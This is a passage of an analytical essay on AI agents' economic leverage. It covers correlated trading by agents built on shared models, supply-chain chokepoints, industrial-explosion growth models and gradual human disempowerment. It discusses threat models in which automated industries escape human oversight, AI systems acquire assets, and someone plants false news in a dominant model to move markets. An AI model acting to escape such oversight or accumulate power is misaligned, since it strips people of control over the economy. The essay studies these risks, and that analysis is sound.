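Agents built on the same model may move together even if nobody tells them to. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) shows mathematically that a shared model creates a risk that adding more agents cannot dilute. Using different models may not solve the problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites research showing that models agree more as they become more capable, and adds that their shared errors can build up when each agent reacts to the results of the others' actions.

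Kohli's October 2026 model of AI-managed wealth is the most detailed attempt to measure the effect. Each client's agent forms a view of the market, chooses investments, checks the risk and trades. The simulated market starts from historical returns on 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' trades then move prices.

Kohli first calculates how many independent investors the agents' views are equivalent to. For a large number of clients, the answer is

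N = 1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)],

where h is the part of an agent's view that is specific to the client, ρ is the part of the models' views that all providers share, and H is Hirschman's index applied to the providers' market shares. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of chatbot use, which makes H about 0.66. With h = 0.4 and ρ = 0.48, N is 2.0. Millions of clients would hold views no more diverse than those of two independent people. Even if the market were split evenly among countless providers, N would rise only to 3.5, because the models themselves agree so much.

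The simulated market-wide falls happened when automatic risk rules required many agents to reduce their shareholdings at once. Similar views did not cause these falls, because an agent that likes one company's shares usually sells another's to buy them. Shared opinions therefore mostly move money between companies.

| Simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall caused by agents in the worst 1% of five-day periods, if they manage 1% of the market | 0.6% |
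| The same, if they manage 5% | 1.4% |
| The same, if they manage 15% | 2.2% |
| Size of such falls compared with automated advice reviewed monthly | 1.47 to 1.90 times |
| Effect on such falls of splitting clients among ten equal providers | none measurable |
| Effect of varying the risk rules, spreading out sales and capping trading under stress | 63% smaller |

In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points, compared with an actual fall of about 40%. But in a replay of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, which made the final low slightly shallower.

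Having many providers did help when only one of them made a mistake. When Kohli gave one provider's agents false bad news for five days, the market fell by about 1% if that provider served 80% of clients, but by only 0.2% if it was one of ten equal providers. Anyone who could plant such news in the dominant provider's model could therefore move the market, even though the agents had no common aim and made no demands.

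The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The simulation also leaves out professional traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them. The 8.6 points are therefore more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a prediction of losses. The mechanism has a precedent in the crash of October 1987, when funds managing $60–90 billion followed similar formulas for selling as prices fell.

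*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) contrasts agents with people, whose correlated behaviour it describes as always intentional. The 1987 case also weakens that contrast, because people can follow the same formula without planning to act together. The paper is more convincing when it argues that competition law deters firms from colluding, but agents trained on similar data may settle on the same strategy with no agreement between their owners.

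### Reasons to doubt that agents would have much to withhold

Competition is the most obvious limit on leverage. If one developer's agents refuse to serve a customer, a rival has a strong incentive to take the business, and because power is nonlinear, even a small rival may be enough. This argument is convincing for a single customer that can switch quickly, but weaker when a whole industry has to switch at once or when the same government can give orders to all the leading developers. In Kohli's model, competition among providers also did not stop agents from selling at the same time.

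Contracts and courts also limit this leverage. A supplier that stops deliveries to extract better terms can expect a lawsuit, and regulators can order a utility to keep serving its customers. In Clayton and colleagues' theory, states have power mainly where complete contracts are impossible or hard to enforce, so the theory should apply less well to two companies in a country with effective courts. However, an interruption can cause damage before a judge hears the case, and a private contract offers little protection when the government orders the supplier to stop.

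Enforcing the law also requires someone to hold responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that current law traces harm to a person or organisation with obligations, and raises the question of what happens if an agent has no such principal, perhaps because it outlived the company that set it up. Enforcement may become harder still if AI systems stop needing people. In the bargaining model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), legal protection for people is sufficient only while AI's dependence on them plus what it would lose in a conflict exceeds the share that people need. After that point, laws would still protect people if they continued to bind AI, but the model does not guarantee that they would continue to bind it.

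Ownership seems to determine who holds the leverage more directly, since the owner of an agent can switch it off. Clayton and colleagues note that a hegemon with a controlling stake in a foreign company does not need threats, because it can tell the company what to do. Similarly, a wholesaler does not have to bargain with its own software. This is a good reason to expect owners and developers to hold most of the leverage for now, with agents as their tools.

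The objection assumes that owners can use their authority in practice. A wholesaler that has kept no dispatchers, for example, can legally switch off its agent, but the pharmacies it supplies would receive no deliveries the next morning. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) expects that people will be unable to oversee many markets in real time where agents make thousands of decisions in an instant, and recommends setting limits in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ordinary delegation, in which people can still change the objectives and rules, from a permanent loss of that ability.

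## What automated industries need from people and from one another

An automated industry still has suppliers, which are listed in its column of the input-output table. Agents need chips, buildings, electricity, network connections and repairs, so the industries that supply these have leverage over the agents and over whoever runs them. People still do much of the work in the supplying industries, which gives them some of this leverage. Their leverage would shrink if automated industries could get everything they need from one another.

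### The supply chain behind AI

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, divides the supply of AI into five layers: computing power, infrastructure such as data centres, data tools, models, and applications. The top seven of the world's 20 largest AI firms are all American, and together they are worth more than twice as much as the other 13. At the end of 2024, the largest AI firms accounted for 21% of capital spending and 11% of revenue among listed American companies outside finance. In Korea, the figures were 26% and 12%.

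A firm's market value is a poor guide to whether it could stop the others. Market values cover whole companies, including Apple's phone business. TSMC, which makes chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them, are much more specialised than Apple, but data centres could not expand for long without their products. OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the best models, but Frost and colleagues note that they have little presence in the markets for chips and cloud computing. Both are trying to change this through partnerships and investment deals.

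The large listed American companies depend less on other companies than they used to. In the early 2000s they operated in two of the five layers on average, and they now operate in three or four. A company that designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models has fewer suppliers that could cut it off.

Countries also specialise. According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Asian Economies Dominate Global AI Supply Chain Space*, Taiwan dominates chip production, China dominates exports of rare earths, and the United States controls software, cloud infrastructure and chip design. Each of the three governments could interrupt a different stage of production, and each depends on the other two for the rest. Atradius' *Concentration risks in the global AI supply chain* (2026) cites a World Trade Organization figure of $3.1 trillion for exports of AI-enabling goods in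 2024, three times the 2014 level.

Electricity is harder to trade over long distances, which gives local suppliers leverage. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* counts hundreds of planned American data centres that would each need more than 300 megawatts, and many would need more than 1,000. Developers often want to finish them in two or three years, a pace and scale that the report calls unprecedented for electric utilities.

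AI data centers spend little of their revenue on electricity, but they cannot run without it. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of articles on how fast an automated economy could grow, estimates that a server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling. The server earns about $140,000 a year, of which about $5,300 (3.8%) goes to electricity. If the power were cut off, the operator would lose about 26 times as much revenue as it saved on electricity. Since it also could not move the building, a utility that was free to bargain could demand far more than its normal price, which is one reason regulators limit what utilities can charge.

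Some suppliers could stop AI at once, while others could only slow it down. A data centre that loses electricity or its network connection stops serving customers within minutes unless it has backup. If it can't get repairs, it loses capacity over months as equipment fails. A chip embargo limits growth long before it interrupts current work, because existing chips keep running. Control over chip exports would therefore do little to help a government halt agents already running an industry.

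Human labour is part of this supply chain too, particularly in repair, which many industries need and which is hard to automate. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a stage in which AI directs human workers in physical production, before robot factories can run without them. They guess that better direction, better-run organisations and a move of workers into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold during this stage. If they are right, production could grow enormously while still needing people.

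### Industries that trade with one another

People would lose this leverage if automated industries no longer needed them as suppliers. The blogger Scott Alexander explored the idea in a 2016 essay about automated corporations that could form a self-sufficient economy. An automated mine, for example, might sell metal to an automated robot maker and buy its robots.

In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a similar scenario, the "production web". Each company automates to keep up with its competitors, without setting out to exclude people. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until people can no longer follow what they do or easily stop them. In 2024, Critch wrote about "industrial dehumanization", in which one industry after another stops needing people.

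These scenarios depend on whether companies would be motivated to behave this way and whether a group of industries could keep going on its own products. Input-output tables can help answer only the second question.

### A test for self-sufficiency

A group of industries can sustain itself if it buys nothing essential from outside and produces more of each product than it uses. David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published a test for the second condition in 1949. Let A be the matrix of technical coefficients for the group alone. The group can produce a surplus of every product if the leading principal minors of I − A (the determinants of its top-left square blocks, from the first entry to the whole matrix) are all positive. In the three-industry example they are 0.90, 0.61 and 0.515, so the group passes.

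Another way to run the test is to check that the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which successive rounds of purchases shrink, and in the example it is 0.47.

The same number gives the fastest possible growth. John von Neumann worked out how quickly an economy could expand if it put its entire surplus back into production. If every round uses up 47% of what it produces, reinvesting everything multiplies output by 1/0.47, or about 2.1. This requires the industries to be in the right proportions:

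| | Digital services | Manufacturing | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of one round | 136 | 200 | 100 |
| Inputs used up in producing it | 64 | 94 | 47 |
| Output of the next round if producers reinvest everything | 290 | 427 | 214 |

The digital services industry has to be about a third larger relative to the other two industries than in the original table, because households no longer buy anything and the other industries need more digital services as they expand.

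The calculation also treats labour as free. Suppose instead that agents replace all the workers and the digital industry charges as much for the agents as the workers' wages. The digital coefficients then rise from 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.60, 0.425 and 0.30. The largest eigenvalue rises to 0.76, so output can grow by a factor of only 1.3 per round. The group still passes, but most of its former surplus goes into running the agents.

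Manufacturing and Energy cannot form a self-sufficient group because both need digital services, which neither produces. Their four coefficients alone have an eigenvalue of 0.40, which would suggest even faster growth, by a factor of 2.5, but that calculation leaves out the digital services they need.

A table measured in money passes the Hawkins–Simon test whenever every industry's purchases cost less than its sales, which is almost always the case. The American economy passes, and so would most groups of profitable industries. It is harder for a group to meet the other condition, that it buys nothing essential from outside. The coefficients alone cannot show whether it does. They omit machines and buildings, as well as labour, since wages are not purchases from another industry. They may also include products the group could do without, such as canteen meals for workers it no longer employs.

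### Why the simple growth figure is far too high

Because the coefficients leave out investment, the factor of 2.1 applies to an economy that can double its steel production by buying twice as much ore and electricity, without building another steel mill. The factor is also per round, and a round has no fixed length. If a round took a month, output would grow more than 9,000-fold in a year.

To correct for this roughly, suppose labour is still free, but every industry in the example needs $2 of machinery for each dollar of annual output. Manufacturers make all the machinery, and 5% of it wears out each year. Delivering a dollar of manufactured goods takes $2.22 of output across the economy (the backward linkage), so adding a dollar of annual capacity takes 2 × $2.22, or about $4.45, of output. If the economy put all its output into new capacity, it could add 22% a year. After subtracting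 5% for wear, it would grow at 17% a year and double in about four years.

The capital figures, like the rest of the example, are invented. The growth of a real automated economy would depend on how much equipment its industries need and how long that equipment lasts.

### The industrial explosion calculations

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses American data to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The main assumptions are that AI and robots can do all the work in production, and that each industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods.

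*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the details. Binder starts from the 2017 tables for 398 American industries and adds official data on each industry's equipment, buildings and depreciation. The model includes highways, water systems and public power stations, which brings the capital stock to about $34 trillion. Growth at a steady rate g requires

x = Ax + Rx + gKx,

where x lists outputs, Ax is what industries use up as inputs, Rx replaces worn-out capital, and K gives the capital needed per dollar of annual output. The highest g that satisfies this equation, with all outputs positive, is the maximum growth rate.

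To replace labour, the model adds a robot industry and a computing industry. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it can operate almost continuously. One server replaces about 130 people, a figure based on a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The table shows how long output takes to double as Binder adds each complication to the ones above it.

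| Assumption added | Plants keep their current hours | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing replace labour at the estimated cost | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Extracting minerals and replacing fossil fuels raise costs | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New equipment and buildings take time to come into use | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

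The cost of robots and computers has surprisingly little effect on growth. Even if both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy would double in about two years at current hours, before counting the complications in the lower rows. Energy matters more, since quadrupling the economy would nearly exhaust the world's oil. A fully electrified economy powered by solar panels and batteries would grow at 0.45 a year instead of 0.79, before counting construction delays. This estimate is optimistic because it includes only four hours of storage, which Binder agrees is too little.

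Data from other countries give similar results. With free labour and current hours, growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures Binder considers unreliable. The American rate is 0.54 in this comparison, which uses only 45 industries.

An economy growing at the maximum rate would have a very different mix of industries:

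| Industry | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Robots | | 1.4% |
| Data centres | | 0.5% |

The industries that agents have entered first are therefore not the ones a self-sufficient economy needs most. Agents could run much of banking and software without bringing the automated economy much closer to building its own factories.

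Binder's method also hides some possible bottlenecks. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that making the most advanced chips might be too complex for output to double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required and that producers can compensate for long lead times by expanding further, but acknowledged that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. This is a serious weakness, because an input can be hard to expand or replace even if it accounts for little spending. The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, so it assumes that American factories could make the advanced chips the country now gets from Taiwan, using the same mix of inputs and equipment as the average American chip plant.

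According to a note introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, the analyses show that such an explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation assumes full automation, and Binder says current AI systems are not close to it.

### How long the transition would take

Today's economy could not grow at the maximum rate immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses 71 industries to calculate the fastest route to the mix of production that allows maximum growth, while keeping people's consumption at its current level. On this route, machinery and metal production double within months. Utilities are the slowest of the key industries to expand, because they are already large and power stations need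 a lot of capital.

If plants run around the clock, utilities take 2.4 years to double their output, or about four years with realistic construction times. If the economy also invests only half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Repurposing existing capital saves no more than a few months, because most of it is already in use and houses are of little use for factory production.

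The simulated robot population passes 20 million after about four years and reaches the hundreds of millions by year eight. The world's actual stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to *The Industrial Explosion*. That is weak evidence against the simulation, because nobody was trying to build robots as fast as possible, but it shows how different conditions would have to be for robots to multiply that quickly.

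Because utilities grow slowly, an automated economy that could quickly make its own machinery might still have to buy power from existing suppliers for several years. Electric utilities, and the governments that regulate them, could therefore keep their bargaining power longer than most other suppliers. The transition model assumes that these utilities and governments cooperate. It also assumes that automation is complete on the first day, so any period in which robots still need human electricians would add to the time the model estimates.

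### Financing automation without workers' savings

Building machines requires savings as well as materials, and part of those savings comes from wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could pay for itself. They divide income between workers, owners of physical capital, and owners of "artificial labour", meaning AI that does a worker's job but can be owned and expanded like a machine. Breakaway occurs when

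savings from capital income + savings from artificial-labour income ≥ investment needed to continue automating.

Suppose workers earn 60 and save 10%, while owners earn 40 and save 40%. Workers then save 6 and owners save 16. If continued automation requires an investment of 20, it still depends on workers' savings. Suppose further automation lowers workers' income to 40 and raises owners' income to 58. Owners then save about 23, which is enough even if the required investment rises to 22.

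Total income in this example falls from 100 to 98. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate one of Edhan and Hellman's main results, that automation can bring breakaway closer even if it reduces output, because it shifts income towards the people who finance more automation. They also find that breakaway need not mean lower wages. If AI is a poor substitute for human workers, accumulating more of it raises labour income.

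Being able to finance automation is different from being able to produce everything it needs. A company could pay for its data centres from profits alone and still depend on Taiwanese chips. A group of robot factories might make every part it uses but rely on pension funds for the money to expand. The model gives conditions for breakaway but does not predict when it would happen. Breakaway may have only a modest effect on leverage, because millions of separate savers are in no position to threaten anyone, although a few large pension funds might be.

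### Weak links

Binder's results depend on automating every task that production needs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, expect the tasks that remain to hold back growth for decades. They call these tasks weak links. In their model, tasks complement one another, so that abundant output of one does little to make up for scarcity of another. If AI could do a fixed set of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

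(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ. The formula gives these increases in GDP:

| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

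Unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 1% at the preferred elasticity. The same low elasticity that limits the gain from having more of an input also makes losing it very damaging, as in the case of gas. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) similarly argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because damaging one link can harm the whole chain.

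Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which AI automates research as well as production. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have in American business since 1950, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

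These simulations rest on shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms automated in the past, a step they call "heroic". They also warn that the numbers in their March draft may change. By July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cited growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, presumably from a newer version. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly on the view that automation will arrive sooner than the model allows.

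The disagreement with Binder is smaller than the growth rates suggest. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth when every task becomes automatable. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automating research. The main dispute is over how soon the last essential tasks will be automated and how much they would hold back production until then.

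Jones and Tonetti calculate that if people still have to do 5% of tasks, doing the other 95% infinitely well would multiply output by 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 3.6 when σ is 0.3. Binder argues that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining 5%.

The gap comes mostly from how the two calculations treat displaced workers. The first leaves the amount of work on the remaining tasks unchanged, while Binder's has 20 times as many people doing it. Combining the two gives 3.6 × 20, or about a 72-fold increase, if all tasks start out equally important and anyone can do any of them. But an accountant needs time to become an electrician, so the actual increase would depend on how quickly people could retrain. Until enough others had retrained, people who already had the skills still needed would have considerable leverage,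 provided they could act together.

### Whether part of the economy could grow alone

Aggregate models such as Jones and Tonetti's treat the economy as one production process in which every task contributes to a single output. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline* (2026), a January post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this assumption. The post was a reply to another forum post, but its argument also applies to weak links. Mines and factories do not need ten times as many lawyers or doctors to produce ten times as much metal. A part of the economy that makes most of its own inputs could therefore grow quickly while the rest did not grow.

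The post describes an automated core of mining and manufacturing that trades with the rest of the economy only for a few products it cannot make, such as semiconductors. Its author, a former manufacturing engineer, expects AI to make this possible by designing machinery and keeping automated production lines running. The post gives no input-output calculation for this core, so its size and the number of outside products it would need are guesses.

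A commenter on *The economy is a graph not a pipeline* objected that nearly every industry is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire. The commenter argued that an independent core would therefore have to make almost all such staples at competitive prices, and would need to be about as large as a big country's economy. The author answered that the core would still be much smaller than today's economy, most of which serves consumers.

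Binder's table of output shares supports the author only in that a growing industrial economy could leave out most consumer services. It also supports the commenter, since it still lists the inputs for hundreds of connected industries and includes no small core that could replace them. A better test would start with machinery, metals, energy and chips, then add every industry they cannot operate without until the group needed nothing from outside. No study seems to have done this. It would require ratings of essential inputs like those of the British analysts, extended to capital goods and excluding canteens and offices for human workers.

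The graph argument and the weak-links argument are partly about different quantities. Jones and Tonetti measure GDP, while Binder measures physical output. GDP includes services such as kindergartens and nursing homes, and people who value those services will not be much better off with 100 times as much steel. GDP could therefore grow modestly while a largely automated industrial sector grew very fast. The physical measure is usually more relevant to leverage, which depends on whether the sector can make what it needs.

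Industries that grow separately can still depend on outside suppliers. Suppose Manufacturing and Energy, producing 200 and 100, automate all their own work and buy only digital services from outside. They need 50 of those services and have a surplus of 180 to pay for them, so they can expand as long as the digital industry sells to them. If they grow tenfold and use the same inputs per unit of output, they need 500, which is five times the digital industry's present output. The digital industry then has to grow too, or the two industries have to use less of its services or learn to produce them themselves.

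The share of inputs bought from outside is therefore a poor measure of how much leverage outsiders have. Outsiders could still stop a group that made 99% of its own inputs if the last 1% were an advanced chip or a specialised repair that only they could provide.

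## What the tables can say about gradual disempowerment

People could lose influence over the economy long before a group of automated industries could operate without them. Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and their argument doesn't depend on a threat to withhold supplies or on an AI trying to seize power. The economic part of their argument concerns people's work and spending, and input-output tables contain figures on both.

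### How influence could fall without a seizure of power

The argument starts with why economies serve people at all. People steer the economy deliberately when they choose what to buy and how to vote. Companies and governments also need people to do the work, so they have to keep workers healthy, trained and reasonably cooperative. How much this need protects people is easy to overlook because every economy so far has needed workers.

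AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A firm that replaces its clerks with cheaper agents can undercut one that doesn't, so firms automate even if nobody wants to make people less important. People who lose their wages buy less, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. Agents also take over decisions about purchasing and investment.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in one area to make losses elsewhere harder to resist. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on their taxes.

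The economist Tyler Cowen objected that people had never controlled civilisation, and said he saw no convincing reason to expect AI systems to collude against them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the argument requires neither collusion nor disobedience. Nobody has ever been in charge of the whole economy, but its dependence on people's cooperation kept it from drifting too far from what they wanted. Competition among obedient AI systems could remove that limit.

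Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live well but have less and less influence over what the economy does. Suppose the example economy's GDP triples from 205 to 615 while wages fall from 56% to 20% of GDP. Total wages rise from 115 to 123, so workers are slightly richer despite their much smaller share. In the absolute case, people can no longer secure what they need, perhaps because automated firms outbid them for land and energy.

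### The human labour in a product

An industry's own payroll is a poor guide to how much human work its products require, because suppliers do part of the work. The Leontief inverse can add up wages at every stage, just as it adds up output. Let w list each industry's wages per dollar of output, which are 0.50 in Digital services, 0.225 in Manufacturing and 0.20 in Energy. The wages behind a dollar of each final product are then

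h′ = w′(I − A)⁻¹.

For manufactured goods, this gives

0.50 × 0.379 + 0.225 × 1.563 + 0.20 × 0.282 = 0.60.

Of these 60 cents, 35 go to people in manufacturing, 19 to people in digital services and 6 to people in energy.

Suppose agents take over all the work in Digital services, the 50 that the industry paid in wages becomes profit, and all prices and quantities stay the same. The wage content of a dollar of manufactured goods falls from 60 cents to 41, so the goods contain almost a third less paid human work even though manufacturers have not automated any jobs. A survey of factory employment would not show this drop.

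The table shows the wages behind a dollar of each final product when agents take over different parts of the economy.

| Work that agents take over | Digital services | Manufactured goods | Energy | Total wages in the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 115 |
| All of Digital services | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 65 |
| All of Manufacturing | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 70 |
| All of Energy | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 95 |
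| 43% of the work in every industry | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 65 |

GDP is 205 in every row. Automating Digital services removes the 50 that the industry paid in wages, so wages fall from 56% of GDP to 32%. The Leontief inverse is not needed to calculate this fall, but it shows which final products lose human work.

In reality, quantities would change, because people who lose their wages have to spend less. Suppose the digital workers buy 50 less of manufactured goods, and the owners who gain the 50 spend it on digital services. GDP stays at 205, but digital output rises from 100 to 139 and manufacturing output falls from 200 to 132. Wages fall again, from 65 to 48, because spending has moved from manufactured goods, which take human work to produce, to digital services, which take very little. If workers respond to each further loss in the same way, wages settle at about 39, a third of their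 original level.

This is a simple version of the feedback Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it depends heavily on what the owners buy. If they spent the 50 on manufactured goods, wages would stay at 65.

### What wages leave out

Wages do not show who makes the decisions. If an agent chose every supplier and set every price in Manufacturing while people kept running the machines, the industry might still pay 45 in wages. Gondauri and Batiashvili expect human work to shift towards supervision, judgement and the power to override AI. But a supervisor who can stop an agent may earn the same as one who approves whatever it proposes, so the labour content of a product can stay high after people have lost control of how firms make it.

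The calculation also doesn't show who owns the automated firms. The 50 that digital workers lose might go to three founders or to three million future pensioners, and people's influence over the economy would differ between these cases even though total wages would be the same.

It also assumes that displaced workers find no other jobs. If the digital workers in the example found new jobs at their old pay, total wages would not fall. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a different outcome, in which some workers gradually move into producing AI as it becomes more productive. In that model, the wages of those who stay in final production rise in step with GDP.

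Finally, total wages are a poor measure of workers' bargaining power. Energy workers earn only 20 of the 115. If agents did all the work in the other two industries, that 20 would be the only wage income left, but a strike by energy workers could still stop every factory.

### Proposed measures of disempowerment

Statistical offices already publish labour's share of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues propose supplementing it with measures of AI's role, including the three in this table. No dataset covers any of these three directly.

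| Proposed measure | Nearest available data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Surveys of AI use, figures on AI investment and first estimates of cloud spending | Income from AI, separate from wages and other profits |
| Share of major corporate decisions made by AI | Census survey answers on AI use in strategy and business development | Whether AI made the decision or only advised |
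| Unsupervised AI spending | Anthropic's records of human involvement in agents' tool calls | Amounts of money, and agents from other developers |

AI's share of GDP could be misleading even if it were measured perfectly. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* defines a version of this share as the value of AI used in production divided by the value of final output. In the paper's model, the share is zero until AI becomes productive enough to use, rises while AI replaces workers, and then stops at a ceiling that depends on how much of production relied on replaceable labour. AI can keep improving after that without changing the share. A flat share could therefore mean either that AI had stopped spreading or that it had already replaced all the workers it could.

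*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that adoption figures don't separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. A programmer who has AI write all their code, for example, may be getting more of what they want. The post suggests combining adoption figures with interviews and other social research on people who use AI in a particular way.

*AI for Human Agency*, a research proposal motivated by the lack of usable measures, divides disempowerment into three losses: people can no longer follow how others make decisions, they cannot decide without AI's help, or their decisions have no meaningful effect. Labour content is only loosely related to the third loss and provides no information about the first two.

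Unsupervised spending seems the closest of the proposed measures to control, and there is a theoretical reason to expect it to grow. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of checking the result. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of automation, while checking still takes human time. The danger lies in tasks that are cheap to automate but whose results are too expensive to check.

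Suppose an agent does a $100 job for $1, and checking its work properly costs $60. The firm saves $39 if it checks and $99 if it does not. It gains by skipping the check whenever mistakes would cost it less than $60, even if they would cost its customers far more. Catalini and colleagues argue that output can then look impressive while less of it is what people wanted.

They also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink. Junior employees learn by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer people who can later judge an agent's results. This is a theory without measurements of how quickly it might happen, but it suggests surveying how much money agents commit without anyone checking the transaction.

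### Would owning capital preserve people's influence?

Humans could lose their wages and still keep their influence if they own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among them may keep those wages low, and governments can tax them. The notes conclude that power would become concentrated among a few people. Their rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

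In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2024) compares the owners of today's capital to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Most of the new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to newcomers. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, and doubts that people could spread their investments widely enough to own a constant share of all of it.

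Part of the argument is arithmetical. If the existing owners fail to capture all the gains from growth, their share of the total shrinks with every round. The speed depends on how much they fail to capture. Suppose AI systems keep a fixed percentage of what people's capital earns, and everyone reinvests everything:

| Part of the gains on people's capital that AI systems keep | Doublings of the economy before people's share halves |
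|---|---|
| 1% | 138 |
| 20% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 2.4 |

A leak of 1% would hardly matter for generations at ordinary growth rates. Millidge thinks existing owners have probably captured less than half of new value, both in the Industrial Revolution and today. That would make the last row the relevant one, but the historical comparison is weak support for using it. Aristocrats lost their share to other people, who could own factories and defend their property in court. AI systems would need a way to acquire assets before they could take a share like this.

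*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations that AI systems run and people own. It suggests that the owner of a successful corporation might rationally offer its AI a salary, in the form of permission to use some of the corporation's assets for the AI's own goals. It also addresses the objection that such corporations would hasten gradual disempowerment, arguing that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case.

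Millidge's stronger point is that ownership gives people less control than it seems. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to supervise any of them. This knowledge gap would be wider if the managers were AI systems that worked faster than people could follow. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition gives owners no reason to let AI own capital, since an owner can compete by telling an AI to make as much money as possible without checking in. That protects the owner's income but leaves the AI to decide what the company does.

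Ownership also protects only those who have it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes a trend towards investment returns that wealthy private investors can get but ordinary savers can't, especially from AI startups. It argues that after full automation, essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality would be a global and highly progressive tax on capital, unless the rich became unprecedentedly generous. A worker with no shares might notice little difference between an economy controlled by a few hundred people and one that nobody controls.

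### Would political power survive?

Governments could replace lost wages through taxes. In the example, automating Digital services raises profits and taxes from 90 to 140. Transferring 50 of the 140, or 36%, to the displaced workers would fully restore their income. Even if agents did all the work in all three industries, replacing the original wages would take 56% of GDP, which is a very high level of redistribution but one the economy could afford.

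Whether governments would do this is a political question. Millidge accepts that human political power will probably outlast economic power, and expects welfare states to pass on part of the surplus. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that slow change gives people time to understand the problem and respond, possibly with help from AI. It also questions how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would all lose control if their own AI systems warned them truthfully.

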